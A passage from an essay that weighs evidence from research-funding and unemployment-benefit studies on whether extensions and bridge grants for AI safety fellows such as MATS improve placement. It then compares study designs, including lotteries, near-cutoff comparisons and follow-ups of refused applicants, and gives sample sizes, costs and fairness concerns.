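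*The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018) measured later research awards, which are closer to placements than publications are. It found that NIH postdoctoral fellowships raised the chance of winning a later NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points. They raised the chance of an R01, the large grant that usually funds a medical researcher's own laboratory, by 4.6 to 6.1 points, or one extra R01 holder for every 16 to 22 fellowships.

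This finding is a reason for caution about treating the 25-point gap in the example above as the effect of support. Even a respected national fellowship made no difference, on balance, to whether most of its holders reached this stage. Some of the benefit may also have come from having the fellowship on a CV, since the same agency awarded both the fellowship and the later grant. A well-known funder's name might help a safety fellow in the same way, but an employer with one vacancy would then be hiring that fellow instead of someone else.

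Not every such scheme has worked. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared winners of a Russian grant competition in medicine with rejected applicants. The grants had no effect on how many articles the scientists published, how often they were cited, or how many defended a doctoral dissertation. Pooling these data with those from similar studies in the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark showed a small benefit. The paper attributes even this to "maturation", because the winners were already publishing more, and young scientists who start out productive tend to increase their output with or without a grant.

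Maturation could also explain part of the gap in MATS's publication record. It affects near-miss comparisons much less, because people just above and just below the cutoff should have similar records. Extensions therefore probably produce some extra papers, as the NIH fellowships did, but fewer than the MATS gap suggests.

Longer support doesn't always bring more benefit. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* reports in its review of earlier research that longer postdocs are not associated with better academic jobs. A postdoc helped people get a permanent-track research post, but their chances fell considerably as time went on. People who have trouble finding a post stay longer, so this doesn't prove that the extra time did harm.

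Extra money can also lengthen a whole field's wait for permanent jobs. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* found that after the NIH's budget doubled, the average time people had spent in their latest postdoc rose by about four months in biomedical fields and fell by about two months in others. Output per person held steady in biomedicine while it declined elsewhere, so the extra time was not wasted. But if funders pay for many more temporary positions while the number of permanent ones stays the same, people can spend longer in the temporary ones. Something similar may be happening in AI safety as extensions grow from four months to as many as twelve.

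### When the money stops

A bridge grant is meant to prevent the damage done by a gap in funding. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) measured that damage for people working in American university laboratories in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*.

An R01 grant normally lasts four or five years, and the head of the laboratory then applies to renew it. The researchers studied only grants that the NIH renewed. In about a fifth of them, the new money came at least 30 days after the old money ended, often because Congress was late in passing a budget or because the application had to be resubmitted. Half of these gaps lasted 88 days or less.

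They linked university payrolls to tax records and compared how people's careers changed after an interruption with how careers changed in laboratories whose money arrived on time:

effect = (interrupted, after − before) − (uninterrupted, after − before)

Any fixed difference between the two groups cancels out. The comparison still assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is plausible because their trends were similar before the grants expired. Controlling for how many times a laboratory had to resubmit its application barely changed the results.

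The main sample was about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories that each depended on a single R01 grant. People in laboratories whose funding was interrupted were 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States afterward, and the difference lasted for at least five years. In the uninterrupted laboratories, the share without a US job rose from 4.2% to 12.3% over the same period, so the interruption added more than a third to the normal increase.

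The effect was largest for postdocs and graduate students, at 6.1 points. The researchers found no effect for faculty, who often have permanent contracts. About half of the people who stopped working in the United States had left the country, judging by the 2020 census, and most of them published less. Those who kept working in the United States earned about 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued.

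Interruptions had no measurable effect on employment in laboratories with several R01s, unlike in those with only one. An earlier paper, *Science, Interrupted* (Tham, 2020), helps explain the difference. It found that laboratories cut spending by more than 20% in an average month around a delay, and by more than 90% in the worst month. Most of the cut came from pay, and it was smaller when the head of the laboratory had other grants.

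Short gaps did at least as much harm as long ones. A delay of 30 to 90 days raised the chance of having no American job by 4.5 percentage points. Longer delays raised it by 1.1 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two estimates could also be chance. Earnings fell by a similar amount after short and long delays. People seem to leave when they learn that the money is uncertain, so it doesn't help if the money arrives two months later. One laboratory head described a technician who had taken another job before the grant came through. Universities sometimes offered bridge funding, but it was usually too small to keep staff.

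For safety fellowships, the most useful lesson is that the timing of a grant may matter more than its size. Like the postdocs in this study, fellows are junior, on temporary arrangements and dependent on one source of money. If a gap of a month or two is enough to push such people out, a small grant decided before the fellowship ends could help more than a larger one decided in February. This also makes the slow start of the funds that succeeded the Long-Term Future Fund more worrying.

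The comparison has limits, though. Laboratory staff had reason to hope that their jobs would continue for years, whereas fellows know the end date from the start and can prepare for it. The staff also lost support for an existing job. A bridge grant supports a search for a new one, and nobody in this study received such a grant.

The size of the effect matters too. Suppose a two-month bridge, at the rate MATS arranges for stipend and housing, completely prevented the 6.1-point loss among junior staff. Each grant would cost $15,360, so the price of keeping one extra person in work would be

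$15,360 ÷ 0.061 ≈ $252,000

With a six-month grant it would be about $755,000. These figures leave out the papers people finish and the higher earnings they keep, so they make the grants look less valuable than they are. But they show how most recipients can be grateful for a bridge grant and do well afterwards even if it changed only a few careers.

The effect of interruptions on foreign fellows is harder to judge. Among laboratory staff, interruptions affected the foreign-born less than Americans, perhaps because universities could sponsor visas that other employers couldn't. But nearly all the foreign-born people who did drop out of American employment left the country. A fellow on a J-1 visa has no university post, and so may be more vulnerable to an interruption than the laboratory staff were.

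### Does longer paid search lead to a better job?

Defenders of bridge grants also argue that people with some income can wait for a suitable job instead of taking the first one they are offered. Unemployment benefits offer a large-scale test of this. In Austria, laid-off workers with long employment records can claim for 39 weeks if they are over 40 and 30 weeks if they are younger. Someone who loses a job a month after turning 40 is much like someone who loses one a month before, apart from the extra nine weeks.

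Nekoei and Weber, in *Does Extending Unemployment Benefits Improve Job Quality?*, used this rule to study about 1.7 million job losses. Workers with the longer benefits were out of work two days longer on average, and their next jobs paid 0.5% more. That increase is small, but the delay was also small because most people found work well before the extra weeks began. Workers with the longer benefits were also slightly less likely to take a pay cut of more than 40%, and they joined firms that paid their other employees better. The gain came entirely from workers who had looked likely to run out of benefits.

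Other studies had mostly found no effect on wages, and one from Germany found a negative effect. Nekoei and Weber explain the disagreement with a model in which benefits do two things at once. Let λ be the chance of finding a job in a given period. When benefits rise at the start of unemployment, then

change in expected wage = λ × (rise in the wage people aim for) − (fall in λ) × (wage they aim for now − wage they can expect later)

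The first part is the gain from being choosier. The second is the loss from taking longer to find a job, which is large if skills, contacts or savings decline during unemployment. As the model predicts, wages rose less where benefits had lengthened unemployment more, both across earlier studies and across 465 estimates for different groups within Austria.

The second part could work differently for a fellow. Someone who spends two months finishing a paper may become more employable, so the delay would help rather than hurt their prospects. Someone whose paper is already out and who spends those months sending applications is closer to the Austrian case. The model therefore adds to the argument for funding fellows to finish their papers, although the study didn't include anyone who was producing research while unemployed.

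Nekoei and Weber also calculate how much more a job must pay to justify waiting for it. If benefits replace a share *ρ* of net pay and the next job lasts *L* months, one more month of searching breaks even when it raises the wage by (1 − *ρ*)/*L*. For a fellow whose next job will last two years, each extra month has to raise the wage by 1.9% (0.45 ÷ 24) with a grant worth 55% of that job's pay, and by 4.2% (1 ÷ 24) without a grant. The grant more than halves the raise needed, though this counts only money, and many fellows would accept lower pay to work on safety.

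The labour markets are very different. Austrian workers could apply to employers across the whole private sector at any time, while safety fellows compete for a few posts that may open once a year. An extra nine weeks helps a lot if it includes a hiring round and very little otherwise. The Austrian study also assumes that people with longer benefits don't take jobs from other workers, which is reasonable in an economy with millions of jobs but much less so in a field with roughly 1,100.

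### Asking the people who were refused

The simplest study would follow everyone who applied for an extension or a grant and compare those who got it with those who didn't. Thomas-Walters suggests using full-time safety work 18 months after the decision as the main outcome and publications as the secondary one. She thinks programmes could collect both from public sources. A study of extensions would also benefit from a short questionnaire about paid work and how long it took to find the first paid position, since public profiles don't reliably show unemployment.

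That last question matters because MATS's stated aim is to get talented people into the field faster. If an extension brought everyone's first job forward by four months, a comparison at 18 months might show no difference. An early difference also disappeared in the laboratories Tham and colleagues studied, where interrupted staff were at first 5 percentage points less likely to work at a university, but after two years the others had left in similar numbers.

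Twenty-seven fellows from winter 2023-24 had no extension, and MATS could start by following up those who applied for one and were turned down. Selection would still affect the comparison with extension fellows, since the refused applicants had weaker endorsements. But if they did just as well, it would be difficult to argue that the extension had a large effect on placement.

### Comparing people near the cut-off

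Thomas-Walters's main proposal is a regression discontinuity study based on application scores. She argues that rankings mean little within a few points of the cutoff, and cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior safety researchers early on and again later. The average rating barely changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale. One of the two people who turned out best had started with a below-average rating.

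A commenter who selects participants for ML4Good objected that some programmes accept everyone above a fixed standard instead of filling a set number of places. The method can still work in those programmes, because it only needs people on either side of the line to be similar. Another commenter warned that members of a selection panel often mean different things by the same score. That is a good reason to distrust rankings, but random disagreement helps the study because it makes selection near the line more random.

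The method is harder to apply to extensions. MATS combines a mentor's evaluation with its own review, so there may be no single score with a cutoff. If staff can approve a fellow they like who scored just below a cutoff, the fellows on either side of it are no longer comparable. The method may work better for funders that rate applications, as the Long-Term Future Fund did.

The ML4Good commenter also argued that a course may exist mainly for the best three of its 15 participants, and that studying applicants who narrowly missed a place reveals nothing about those three. Thomas-Walters answered that the best participants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are fair. MATS could use a study of borderline cases to decide whether to extend 90 fellows or 70, but not whether to offer extensions at all.

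### Drawing lots

A lottery would remove the selection effect, and MATS could limit it to borderline applicants. At the rate estimated for recent cohorts, a cohort of 120 would produce about 113 applications, and accepting 80% would mean about 90 places. Without changing the number of fellows it extends, MATS could accept the 75 best applicants outright, reject the weakest 8, and draw lots among the remaining 30 for the last 15 places.

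Kidd resists randomising who gets into MATS, partly because mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows and want to work only with the best. This objection is weaker for extensions, because MATS could randomise only among fellows whose mentors had already endorsed them.

Lotteries can overstate the benefit of an extension when jobs are scarce. Suppose 60 fellows win an extension and 60 lose, and 42 in each group would have found jobs anyway. If the extension helps five winners take jobs that losers would have got, the result is 47 placements against 37. The study would report a benefit of 17 percentage points even though the extension hasn't changed the total number of people employed. Detecting this requires asking employers. Thomas-Walters suggests asking them, at the moment of hiring, who else was on the final list and what they would have done if this person had not applied. She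 found that none of the 17 programmes had published evidence on this. The closest she found was from 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 placements where the employer wasn't otherwise considering the person it hired.

### Using a funder's closure

When a funder closes suddenly, people lose support for reasons unrelated to their ability. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, so fellows who finished that spring could apply to it and those who finished in December couldn't. Comparing the two groups' placement rates could help show whether support causes placement. But hiring, cohort sizes and other funders' budgets also changed during the year. A researcher would have to subtract from that difference the change in placement rates among fellows who never depended on the fund, such as those on MATS extensions.

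Closures don't always affect everyone equally, either. Oliveira et al. (2026), in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers demographic groups*, count 2,291 active grants that the NIH ended between February and August 2025, withdrawing $2.45 billion. This shock is far larger than any in AI safety, and researchers may eventually be able to use it to study how losing a grant affects a career. They will first have to account for how the terminations varied by demographic group, because a loss that hits some groups harder isn't random.

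The fund raised its standards at the end of 2022, which makes an older and probably better comparison possible. Its managers could compare earlier recipients who would have fallen short of the new standards with 2023 applicants who received similar ratings but no funding. Both groups have had more than three years to find jobs.

### How many fellows would it take?

The number depends mostly on the size of the effect. For two equal groups with placement rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs about

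*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The table assumes that 70% get a placement without support, using the same narrow definition as the earlier example.

| Placement rate with support | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 90% | 59 |
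| 85% | 118 |
| 80% | 290 |
| 76% | 855 |

MATS could detect a 15-point effect with data from four cohorts, or 16 months. At present rates it refuses about 23 extension applicants per cohort. It accepts many more, and the larger group compensates for the smaller one, so about 85 refused applicants and 340 extension fellows would be enough. MATS may not have to wait, because its publication record already covers enough people to detect a difference of about 14 points if MATS could trace them all. However, selection could bias that comparison, because the people without an extension include some who didn't want one.

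Study designs that deal with selection need more people or more time. A regression discontinuity study needs four times as many people as a lottery if scores are spread evenly on both sides of the cutoff and have a straight-line relationship with the outcome. Detecting a 15-point effect would then take about 470 people on each side, far more than any single programme has. Thomas-Walters therefore recommends pooling data across programmes, which would require them to agree on what counts as a placement.

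The lottery described above would put only 15 people in each group per cohort. MATS would need to run the lottery for eight cohorts, or nearly three years, and then wait another 18 months for the last results. Detecting an effect of 6 points, the size Tham and colleagues found for junior staff, would take about 57 cohorts.

Time to a first job would be a more sensitive measure than whether a fellow was placed. If waiting times have a standard deviation of five months, about 98 people in each group would be enough to detect a two-month difference. Cheap support is also easier to test, because a programme can randomise the whole cohort. For example, MATS could give half its fellows structured career coaching from week six and offer it to the others at the end. Two cohorts would provide 120 people in each group. Fellows talk to one another, so some of the coaching would reach the comparison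 group, and the study would slightly understate its effect.

### Cost, delay and fairness

Kidd says that people who understand both evaluation and AI safety are scarce, and that safety funders already struggle to hire. This is a reasonable objection to measuring how much a fellow's research reduces catastrophic risk, but finding out whether someone has a job is much easier. One commenter suggested paying refused applicants $50 to answer a survey. Paying two groups of 118 would cost $11,800, about an eighth of the full cost of one six-month extension. Staff time would probably cost more than the payments, but MATS could be spending more than $20 million a year on extensions at its full rates.

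Another commenter thought programmes at this stage should stop worrying about whether they work, choose a short-term measure of performance and pay a manager to improve it. A manager paid to raise the placement rate could do so by giving extensions to fellows who already had good prospects, as in the first example above. The programme would then get better at selecting people without becoming more useful to them.

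Delay is a stronger objection to a lottery than to a retrospective study. Kidd believes there may be only a few years before AI matches human abilities, and notes that MATS's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. On that view, a lottery with results in 2031 is of little use. But as Thomas-Walters replied, a retrospective study doesn't require anyone to randomise or wait. MATS could study the careers of the fellows it refused in 2024 and have an answer within a few months.

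A programme studying its own past could publish a good result and leave a bad one unpublished, so Thomas-Walters recommends that it post its definitions and planned analysis publicly before anyone looks at the data. Whoever judges the outcomes shouldn't know which fellows had support. Because applicants supplied their information for a selection decision, Thomas-Walters also advises programmes to ask for fresh consent or document a legal basis for using it in a study, and to add a consent box to future application forms.

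Fairness matters most for the lottery. Losing six months' income by chance at a critical point in a career is harsh, even for someone a panel might have rejected anyway. A commenter who favoured lotteries suggested announcing the rules in advance and giving the losers a certificate stating that they had qualified for a place. That would protect part of their reputation but wouldn't replace the income. MATS could also give losers a month or two of basic support. The study would then compare a long extension with a short bridge, which is closer to the choice programmes face. Foreign fellows would need the result several weeks before their visas ended, so that those who lost had time to arrange something else.
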